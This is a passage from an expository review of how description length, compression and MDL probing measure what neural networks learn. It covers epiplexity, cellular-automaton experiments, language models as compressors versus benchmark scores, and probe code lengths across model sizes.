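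Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, attribute the problem to the prior, the probability that a code assigns to each possible setting of the weights, which may be arbitrary. They design codes for transformers that match any other code up to a constant, but only in the limit of unbounded time and memory. Statisticians who use MDL mostly accept that they have to choose the models and the prior themselves. Grünwald and Roos explain that these statisticians choose a collection of models, then a prior, or a more general weighting called a luckiness function, that favours some parameter values over others.

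In practice, at least three things serve as the description language. One is the architecture, which determines what a given number of weights can express, much as the available operations did for the two rules. Another is the training algorithm. In a prequential code, Alice and Bob already share the untrained network and the training algorithm, so whatever the algorithm learns quickly has a short description.

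The description language can also be a set of human concepts. Freeborn's network for addition modulo 113 has a short description in terms of waves, because a few frequencies account for most of its output, but describing it as a table would take thousands of entries. A network might therefore reuse its parts everywhere and still have a long description, because nobody has words for those parts.

### Why nobody can find the shortest program

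Even with the language fixed, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Bédard proves this by turning an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described" in some number of syllables into a program. If an algorithm could compute Kolmogorov complexity, a program could use it to go through all strings in order until it found one with complexity above 20,000 bits, and print that string. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and writing down the number 20,000 takes 29 more, the whole program is about 10,030 bits long. But no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print that string, which is a contradiction.

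We can approach K from above by running more and more programs and noting when a shorter one prints the string, but we can't tell in general when we have found the shortest. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that for functions no algorithm even converges on the length of the shortest program, because no general procedure can tell whether two programs compute the same function. If a network has a finite set of inputs, we could in principle check them all, but with 50,000 possible tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

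Describing the program's text avoids this problem but includes what Hutter calls dead code, which has no effect on the function. A network's description would likewise include weights that never affect its output.

Chaitin proved that every formal system has a length L such that no proof in the system shows that a specific string has complexity above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Researchers can therefore prove that a network needs at most two billion bits, by writing it down in two billion, but they can't prove that it needs at least a million. If the best known code for one network takes three billion bits and the best for another takes two billion, the first network may still have the shorter program.

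### Putting a limit on running time

The shortest program might also be far too slow to run on any realistic computing budget. Hutter proved that one program can be, up to constants, both the shortest that provably computes a function and nearly as fast as any other whose correctness and running time can be proved. This program searches through proofs for faster programs. But the constant added to its running time roughly doubles with each extra bit of proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits could add more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

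Finzi and colleagues therefore build a time limit into the two-part code. Let X be a dataset drawn at random from some source, and let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can, within a time limit T, both generate such datasets and assign a probability to any given one. The best program is

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }, over all P in 𝒫_T,

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over datasets. They define

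S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

The epiplexity S_T (short for epistemic complexity) measures the structure that an observer with computing budget T can extract from the data. The time-bounded entropy H_T measures the rest, which looks random to that observer. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a tiny one that assigns equal probabilities to heads and tails. A series that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

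A larger computing budget can't increase the total description length, since every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But it can move bits between the program and the rest of the description in either direction, so the definition alone doesn't determine whether an observer with more computing power has a longer program.

### Data that only look random

The effect of a computing limit is clearest for pseudorandom generators, which are programs that produce apparently random numbers. A generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. No test that runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, should be able to tell the output from coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage ε. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

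Assuming that they do, Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. Suppose that the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. Any particular output has a short description, namely the generator and the seed. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and find it. For the limited observer, nearly all of the million bits are noise, and the best program is the tiny one that treats them as coin tosses.

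The proof turns any proposed model into a test of whether the model gives a string at least 2ᵗ times the probability that coin tossing would. Because probabilities sum to one, at most one string in 2ᵗ can pass. For t = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. The model runs in polynomial time, so the test does too, and the generator's output can pass at most ε more often than coin tosses do. Adding up these chances for every t from 1 to n shows that the model saves at most 1 + nε bits on average, so a longer program could never save as many bits as its own length adds.

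Under the time limit, the network that has learned nothing is therefore the best model available, even though a short rule produced all the data. Under an ordinary two-part code, any useful model would be better than such a network.

### Three rules of eight bits

Finzi and colleagues found a similar contrast with elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours', so a rule specifies an outcome for each of eight patterns. That takes eight bits, so there are 256 possible rules.

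One experiment ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the final row from the first. It measured the length of the learned program with requential coding, which encodes the training run of a student network that learns from a teacher. The dataset to be described had 100 million tokens.

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the row has simply moved sideways. The networks learned this quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The networks made no progress on this rule, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 has the same formula with the cell and its left neighbour exchanged, so each cell reverses its own value if either neighbour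 is 1. The loss kept falling slowly during training, and entropy was moderate and epiplexity high.

All three rules take eight bits to write down, and two of them share a formula. An observer with unlimited time would need an equally short program for each. The differences come from what an observer with limited time can do with 48 steps of each rule. With 8 steps instead of 48, a transformer learned to predict rule 30 as well as is theoretically possible.

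A predictor may also need methods that the source of the data never used. A novelist can pick the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple example using random sequences made from eight symbols. A table gave the probability of moving from each symbol to the next. They gave a transformer part of the table and hid the rest. The network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far. Its epiplexity was higher than when it was given the whole table or none of it, since in those cases one method was enough.

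### More computation usually means a longer program

Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to grow with the computing budget. They assume that larger networks learn more from each example, and that enlarging only the network or only the training data brings diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best way to use a larger budget is to increase both. A network that trains on more data generally learns more information, so its description gets longer while the remaining entropy falls.

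They also work out a case in which the loss follows a scaling law, a formula that predicts it from the number of weights and training tokens. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, epiplexity grows as the 0.19th power of computation while the budget is small. Ten times the computation then makes the program about 55% longer and cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 15%. For a fixed dataset, epiplexity eventually levels off, but doubling the dataset raises that limit by about 65%.

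If this is right, a network with lower loss tends not to have a shorter model code. The more capable observer predicts better because its program contains more information.

Some of this growth comes from the method of measurement. The simpler of the two estimates is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network's losses on successive examples are 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits. Measured from the final level of 2, the area is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. If one more example brings the loss down to 1, the area becomes 7 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 14 bits. So within a single training run, a lower final loss increases the estimate by arithmetic alone. Using this estimate to show that better networks have longer programs therefore risks the same circularity as using the data code to show that better networks are more systematic.

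The arithmetic doesn't extend to networks of different sizes. A larger network might have losses of 8, 3, 1, 1 and 1, reaching the same final loss as the smaller one with an estimated code length of only 9 bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network can have a shorter code for this reason, and they expect growth mainly because training data increases. Their argument doesn't establish which network has the shorter code at equal loss.

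### When the program gets shorter again

The expectation also has a counterexample. Finzi and colleagues found it by running rule 54 for 64 steps. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others wrote out 16 rows on the way, four steps apart, which made each prediction much easier but took more computation overall.

With small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter two-part code, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Rule 54 produces moving patterns called gliders, which collide in regular ways. A network without enough compute to simulate every step can still learn many of these patterns and use them as shortcuts. Above a certain budget, writing out the rows became the better method, and both the total code and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned to apply the rule repeatedly, which takes a short program and a lot of computation.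 Writing out only 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage.

In principle, the length of the program needed to play chess well also depends on the computing budget. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, needs a network with millions of weights to play well on a moderate budget. With enormously more computation, a short program that searches every line of play would do better.

Finzi and colleagues consider such reversals uncommon. A short program that simulates basic physics might generate much natural data, but no physical computer could run it, so they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any achievable computing budget. This is a judgement about natural data that the proofs don't establish.

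### Is more structure more systematic?

If a systematic observer is one whose knowledge has a short description, an observer becomes less systematic as its epiplexity grows. This definition has the same problem as the empty network, because an observer that treats rule 54's output as coin tosses would count as more systematic than one that has learned how gliders collide.

Not all structure is systematic. If every file in a dataset contains the same random 256-bit key, the best program stores the key once instead of encoding it in every file. Epiplexity then rises by about 256 bits, although no rule has been learned. Storing a phrase book of common sentences would raise it in the same way.

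Another option is to divide the bits saved on the data by the length of the program. Suppose guessing evenly takes 15.6 bits per token, and ten times the computation lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.9. The saving grows by less than 1% while the program grows by 55%, so each bit of program saves about a third less on average. But a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the representation is less systematic, because the added bits may be rules for rarer cases. A grammar also gains less from each new rule as it is extended to unusual constructions.

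The cellular automaton Rule 54 shows why description length alone can't determine how systematic a representation is. As the computing budget grows, an observer goes from guessing, to a catalogue of gliders and collisions, to the rule itself. At each stage the same parts are reused across more cases, so the representation becomes more systematic, but the program gets longer and then shorter. Epiplexity measures the program's length but not how widely its parts are reused.

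Some evidence suggests that extra structure can be reusable. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games recorded with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict, because the network had to work out how the game could have led there. It also gave higher epiplexity at larger computing budgets. After further training on new tasks, networks that had seen the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so a high value doesn't guarantee that any of the structure will help with a particular task.

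## Measuring how well language models compress data

The data code length is easier to measure than the other description lengths that might define systematicity, because it requires only a model's predictions. Researchers have measured it for dozens of language models and compared it with benchmark scores.

### From predictions to a compressed file

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a compression program. The sender and the receiver both have the model, and the sender encodes the whole text as a number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the four letters AIXI. The model in the example gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the sender keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the sender keeps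 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. The sender narrows the interval twice more, for X and I, and then transmits the binary digits 0101010, because the binary fractions that begin with those digits, from about 0.328 to 0.336, all lie inside the final interval.

The receiver reverses the process. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. The receiver then runs the model on A, divides the interval in the same way, and reads off the next letter.

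The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. Each time the width halves, the file needs about one more bit, so its length is the model's total log loss in bits, plus rounding. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the interval is 1/64 wide, the log loss is 6 bits and the file is at most 7 bits long. Rounding adds less than 2 bits to the file, however long the text is.

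Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a compressor yields an equally good predictor if it is monotone, meaning that its codes preserve the alphabetical order of the texts. Arithmetic coding is monotone. For other compressors, the conversion can fail badly if pseudorandom generators exist. Suppose a file consists of a million pseudorandom bits followed by the 256-bit seed that generated them. A compressor can store just the seed, but a model that reads from left to right reaches the pseudorandom bits first and has no practical way to predict them.

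### Counting the model's own size

Delétang and colleagues compressed three one-gigabyte files: text from the English Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. They used Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models, Meta's Llama 2, and small transformers they trained on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. For comparison, they ran the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2.

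The raw compression rate is the size of the compressed file as a percentage of the original. The size-adjusted rate adds the model's size, at two bytes per weight, to the size of the compressed file.

| Compressor | Text, raw | Images, raw | Speech, raw | Text, size-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
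| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 211.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

On raw rates, the largest Chinchilla model compressed every kind of data best. Although it was trained mostly on text, it did better than the specialized formats PNG on images (58.5%) and FLAC on speech (30.9%). (The paper's abstract gives still lower rates for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it had to pick up the patterns in each image or recording from the part it had already seen.

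The ranking changes when the model's size is added to the size of the compressed data. The largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of the one gigabyte of Wikipedia text it compresses. The transformer with 3.2 million weights has the best size-adjusted compression rate in the table.

With enough text, the savings can still offset the model's size. The largest Chinchilla saves about 0.147 gigabytes per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would offset its 140 gigabytes after about 950 gigabytes of text, assuming the rates held. Compared with the smallest Chinchilla, it saves only 0.03 gigabytes per gigabyte and would need about 4,600 gigabytes of text to offset its extra size.

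Neither the raw compression rate nor the size-adjusted rate is a good estimate of how much a network has learned. The raw rate leaves out the size of the weights, while the size-adjusted rate counts every stored bit, including bits the network doesn't need. Gzip shrank one transformer's weights by only about 8%, but methods designed for neural networks can compress weights much further.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could beat standard compressors when its own size was counted in the compressed total. They trained transformers of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, then compressed a gigabyte of each from different sources. At best, they compressed audio to 49% of its original size, against 54% for FLAC. The regularities these networks had found saved more bits than the networks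 took to store. But the networks did worse than standard compressors on types of data absent from their training.

It is also unclear how well large text models compress other kinds of data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, found that every model they tried on images and audio made the files larger. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights expanded their images to 182% of the original size, whereas Delétang and colleagues had compressed images to 53% with a Llama 2 of the same size. The two teams used different images, and the result may also depend on how each team fed raw bytes to a model built for text.

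### Compression and benchmark scores

The best-known evidence that better compressors are more capable comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which covers 31 public models: 19 general-purpose, nine specialized in code and three in mathematics. The models came from many organizations and had between 1.3 and 72 billion weights.

Different models split text into different tokens, so Huang and colleagues measured bits per character instead of bits per token. They used web pages for general knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning, with at least about 100 million characters of each. They chose the most recent material available to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on it. They compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks.

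The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. The models' scores differed from a fitted line by about 3 percentage points on average. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. Mixtral and Jamba, which have different architectures from most of the other models, were also close to the line for coding.

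The correlation depended on the type of text. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. Those models scored higher than their compression predicted, and they gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable words of some test questions, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. A benchmark score can therefore rise through memorization without a matching improvement in compression.

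This is good evidence that models which predict varied text well also tend to answer questions well. It doesn't show that compression produces the ability, because larger models with more training usually improve on both. Compression measures can also follow model size closely. *Compression Hacking* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.935 between the number of weights and a compression score computed from models' internal representations.

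### Different training data and tokenizers

Models trained on different data can compress a text equally well and still differ on benchmarks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. When they plotted one loss against the other, models trained on the same data fell on a smooth curve. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, while changing the model's size or architecture hardly moved it.

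Huang and colleagues may have found a single line despite this because their models varied so much in ability that shifts due to training data were small in comparison. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports a single curve across model sizes and several ways of expanding a limited training set. But for benchmarks that small models almost always fail, it replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer, so part of that result compares one code length with another.

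The strongest recent challenge is from Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They compared 85 versions of a 24-layer network, all trained on the same documents in the same order but with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score was −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for a grammar test. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

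A tokenizer does some of the compression. An untrained network that reads single bytes needs 8 bits per byte. One that reads tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, averaging four bytes each, needs 15.6 bits per token, or 3.9 per byte. Neither network has learned anything, and the difference comes from the tokenizer, which already contains common strings of letters. *Parameter Golf* (2026), on a contest scored in bits per byte, calls the measure "tokenizer-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute that description for this reason.

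The other reason is that a score depends on only some of the bits. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens needs about 135 bits for an average correct answer. About 95 of these are for producing one of the listed options instead of some other text, and only 40 are for choosing the right one. In trained models too, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part, which doesn't affect multiple-choice accuracy. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which two models have the same code length because both assign a probability of 0.4 to each of the seven tokens in "Where's my tiramisu?" One model ranks the correct token first every time, while the other always gives a wrong token 0.5 and so gets none of them right.

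These results don't contradict the strong correlation across the 31 public models. The 85 versions were similar in ability, and their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between training runs, so there was little real variation for any measure to predict. Large differences in compression seem to be a good guide to capability, but small ones may reflect the tokenizer.

### Training a model further

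The relation between compression and ability can hold after further training, as it did when Meta trained Llama 2 on more code to make CodeLlama. Li and colleagues found that the model's compression rate on recent code improved from 4.5% to 3.5%, while its rate on recent scientific papers worsened from 9.1% to 9.9%. Its score on a programming test rose from 12.8 to 33.5, while its MMLU score fell from 45.3 to 36.9. A single number could not have described both changes, because the model improved in one area and got worse in the other.

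Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, first found no clear correlation between the published scores of newer code models and how well they compressed data. Some models often left answers empty or used the wrong format, and others may have gained from seeing similar questions in training. The researchers therefore gave every model the same light training on 4,995 examples and tested them on a wider range of programming tasks. They then found a logarithmic rather than linear relation, with a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. A given improvement in compression thus raised scores more for models that already compressed well.

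Huang and colleagues excluded models that had been heavily fine-tuned to answer users' requests, because such models are no longer trained to predict arbitrary text. They can become more useful while getting worse at compressing web pages. Researchers could instead compare the original model's compression with its fine-tuned version's scores, but these may not correlate either. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) cites studies in which models with lower loss often did better after fine-tuning, for example in translation. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that very long initial training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. The strong correlations therefore apply mainly to models before fine-tuning, but most people use fine-tuned models.

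### Measuring agents in bits

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends the measure to agents, systems in which a language model uses tools, looks up documents or checks its own work. The sender and receiver share the whole system, including its tools, and the measure counts only the extra bits the receiver needs to reproduce a target. When several answers are acceptable, the system can generate candidates from numbered random seeds, and the sender transmits the number of a seed that produces an acceptable answer. Choosing among 32 seeds takes 5 bits. If no seed works, the sender uses arithmetic coding instead.

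Each tool's value is the number of bits it saves. In 100 chess games, limiting the model's predictions to legal moves reduced the code length from 9.8 to 6.5 bits per move. Relevant documents shortened the code for a correct answer from 24.5 to 6.2 bits, while irrelevant ones saved only about 3 bits. In a protein design test, feedback from a checking program raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average code length from 403 to 28 bits. These experiments were small, and Qin and Zhang caution against generalizing from them to deployed agents.

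The agent's code length leaves out the size of its tools, just as raw compression rates leave out the size of the model. The chess rules saved about 2,500 bytes over the 6,005 moves, far less than the size of the chess library that supplied them. By contrast, a tool that reverses lines of text can be written in a few characters, and it saved about 280,000 bytes on a one-megabyte file of backwards text. The language model stayed the same in both cases, so an agent's shorter code may reflect rules in its tools that the model never learned.

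### Remembered text and general rules

A model can also compress text well because it has memorized that text. Li and colleagues tested for this with material from 2017 to 2023, some of it newer than the models' training data. On BBC news from 2017 to 2022, the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA model had a compression rate 0.89 percentage points better than the 7-billion-weight version. On news from 2023, which was in neither model's training data, the gap was 0.55 points, about two-fifths smaller, perhaps because the larger model had memorized more of the events and phrases in the older articles.

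The rest of its advantage did carry over to new articles, but that doesn't make it systematic. Knowing more names and places helps a model predict new articles, and so does a better grasp of grammar. The data code length adds up the savings from both. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) distinguishes what a model has stored in its weights from what it works out from the text in front of it, and the data code length doesn't separate these either. To make either distinction, researchers have to look at the model's internal representations.

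## Measuring how easily a property can be read from a representation

Researchers examine a network with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a model that translates between English and French. If a probe learns to identify the input language from the model's first hidden layer, and its error settles at a low level, that layer carries information about the language.

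Probes can also be used to measure the label code length. This is short if a network represents all nouns alike, because one rule then picks them out, and longer if it represents each noun differently. A network can have low loss on text without making any particular property easy to read. So the claim that more capable models have shorter label codes isn't true by definition, and it could hold for some properties but not others.

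### Why accuracy is not enough

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang demonstrated this in 2019 with control tasks. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used it everywhere the word appeared, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags, but a probe can memorize them. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal the memorization, because the same words appear there too. Listing one of 45 tags for each of 40,000 words takes at most 220,000 bits, which a probe with two million weights can easily store. Probes also do surprisingly well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

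One remedy is to use a smaller probe. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) proves that if a probe's weights can hold far fewer bits than there are random yes-or-no labels, the probe can do little better than guess. Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing the probe settings that give the largest gap in accuracy between the real task and the control task, so the result depends on a search through settings.

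Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They count the bits needed to send the labels, including the bits it takes to get the probe to work. They estimate this number in two ways.

### The online code

The online code is the prequential code with a probe as the model and the network's activations as the probe's inputs. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the part-of-speech tags of 80 words, and there are four possible tags. Without a probe, each tag takes 2 bits, so all 80 take 160 bits.

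Alice sends the first 10 tags with this uniform code, and each later block with a code based on a probe trained on all the earlier tags. The table gives invented code lengths for real tags, which are easy to read from the activations, and for random tags.

| Tags sent | Probe trained on | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | Nothing | 10 × 2 = 20 bits | 10 × 2 = 20 bits |
| Next 10 | 10 words | 10 × 1.2 = 12 bits | 10 × 1.9 = 19 bits |
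| Next 20 | 20 words | 20 × 0.6 = 12 bits | 20 × 1.7 = 34 bits |
| Last 40 | 40 words | 40 × 0.3 = 12 bits | 40 × 1.3 = 52 bits |
| Total | | 56 bits | 125 bits |

The real tags take about a third as many bits as the uniform code, and the random ones about four-fifths. The two final probes could still be equally accurate. Suppose a probe trained on all 80 words can encode either set of tags in 16 bits. The remaining bits, 40 for the real tags and 109 for the random ones, come from having to learn the probe. Fewer of these bits are needed when a probe can learn the property from a few examples.

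Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

### The variational code

The variational code counts the probe's weights directly. Its length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution Alice settles on after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β is from α. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β.

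The first term is small when the weights don't need to be precise. Suppose α is uniform between −8 and 8 for a weight. If the probe works equally well with any value from 2 to 3, specifying that range takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the weight has to fall within a range one sixteenth wide, specifying the range takes 8 bits. If any value works, it takes 0 bits, and the probe can drop the weight.

Voita and Titov used a version that favours dropping whole units. Their probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For real parts of speech, it kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. For random tags, it kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, which leaves nearly eight times as many connections between these layers.

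### Real tags, random tags and random networks

The experiments used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and about 950,000 tagged words of training data. In ELMo, layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while the vectors in layers 1 and 2 also depend on the surrounding words. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
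|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense, because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag for a word like "run" can be noun or verb. But the random tags required over 60% more bits, since the probe had to learn them word by word. At layer 1, the online code needed about 0.1 bits per real tag and 0.55 per random one.

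Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten, while both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could also reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

The ranking of code lengths is more stable than their values. When the probe's hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units to 50, the online code for real tags at layer 1 stayed between 91,000 and 96,000 bits, but the code for random tags grew from 515,000 to 781,000 bits. A single code length is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the probe.

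To compare ELMo with random networks, Voita and Titov kept its word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. These are the results for layer 1, with online code lengths again in thousands of bits.

| Property | Accuracy, trained / random network | Online code, trained / random network |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 570 / 1,081 |
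| Grammatical dependency | 94.0% / 90.3% | 74 / 106 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0% / 93.5% | 27 / 35 |
| Semantic role | 91.9% / 84.4% | 212 / 365 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 92.9% / 90.7% | 51 / 65 |
| Relation between two entities | 75.2% / 69.1% | 8.8 / 11.8 |

The random network needed between 27% and 90% more bits. Part of the contrast with accuracy comes from the scale, because a fall from 97.8% to 95.7% is only 2.1 points but nearly doubles the number of errors. The two codes rank the networks differently in one case, coreference at layer 2, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits) than for the trained one (56,800 bits).

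Random layers were still much better than word vectors alone, which needed 462,000 bits for parts of speech. Even random weights mix in information about neighbouring words, so some of the ease of reading a property from a network comes from its architecture rather than its training.

### Larger models and longer training

The most direct test of the claim for a chosen property would measure the length of its label code in models of many sizes, using the same labels and comparable probes. Few studies come close to this, and most measurements in bits compare models that differ in training rather than size.

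Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, applied the online code to versions of the language model RoBERTa trained on between one million and 30 billion words. For the grammatical and semantic properties they tested, most of the fall in code length came before 100 million words, and the codes hardly changed over the later part of the range. But scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, improved fastest after a billion words.

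Zhang and colleagues also split each code into a part for the labels and a part for the probe. The part for the labels shrank steadily with more training data. The part for the probe was generally smallest for untrained networks, because a probe that can learn almost nothing takes few bits to describe. On many properties, the probe's part began to shrink once there was enough training data, as expected if the rule for reading the property gets simpler, but this pattern wasn't consistent.

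*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) found a similar plateau. Better versions of a model called CoVE generally had shorter codes for phrase types, but versions with losses between 1.9 and 2.5 had codes of indistinguishable length.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed record of changes during training in *Subspace Chronicles*. They applied the variational code to five training runs of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, using nine tasks and up to two million steps. Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. For parts of speech, the probe's score had nearly levelled off by then, but the code kept getting shorter.

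A shorter code late in training may still come from memorizing separate cases. After step 10,000, scores for determiners and pronouns stayed flat, while those for nouns, people and organizations kept rising. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to the model's exposure to more names. They describe their study as correlational, and it covers only one model size.

Most recent studies that use the label code have other aims. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) compares how efficiently models encode the sound features of different languages. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses the code to score explanations of a model's answers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) does include two sizes of BERT, and measures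 how easily a probe can read a person's gender from a biography. Gender was easy to read from the first layer of the larger BERT but not of the smaller one, and it was easiest to read from the last layer of both. Somewhere before that layer, gender was harder to read from the trained networks than from random ones, so a comparison of sizes can depend on the layer.

The largest recent comparison of model sizes measures probe error instead of bits. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labels. One task was to tell true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", from versions with a wrong answer. The error is the chance that a probe ranks a false statement above a true one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba with half a billion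 weights to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion.

Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. The error falls from 0.5 towards a floor as the number of labels increases. Getting halfway to the floor took 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest. By Wu and Wei's fitted formula, a probe with 1,000 labels has an error of about 0.46 on the smallest model and 0.14 on the largest. An online code would probably be much shorter for the larger model, since its probe would start to save bits earlier. The pattern held in four other families of models, but the gains varied. Each doubling of size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 and by 7% in Ministral-3.

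This is good evidence that truth becomes easier to read as models grow, but weaker evidence about systematicity. To represent whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army, a model must have stored that fact, and such facts are separate entries, like vocabulary. A model that stores more of them gives the probe a clearer signal even if it represents truth no more uniformly than before.

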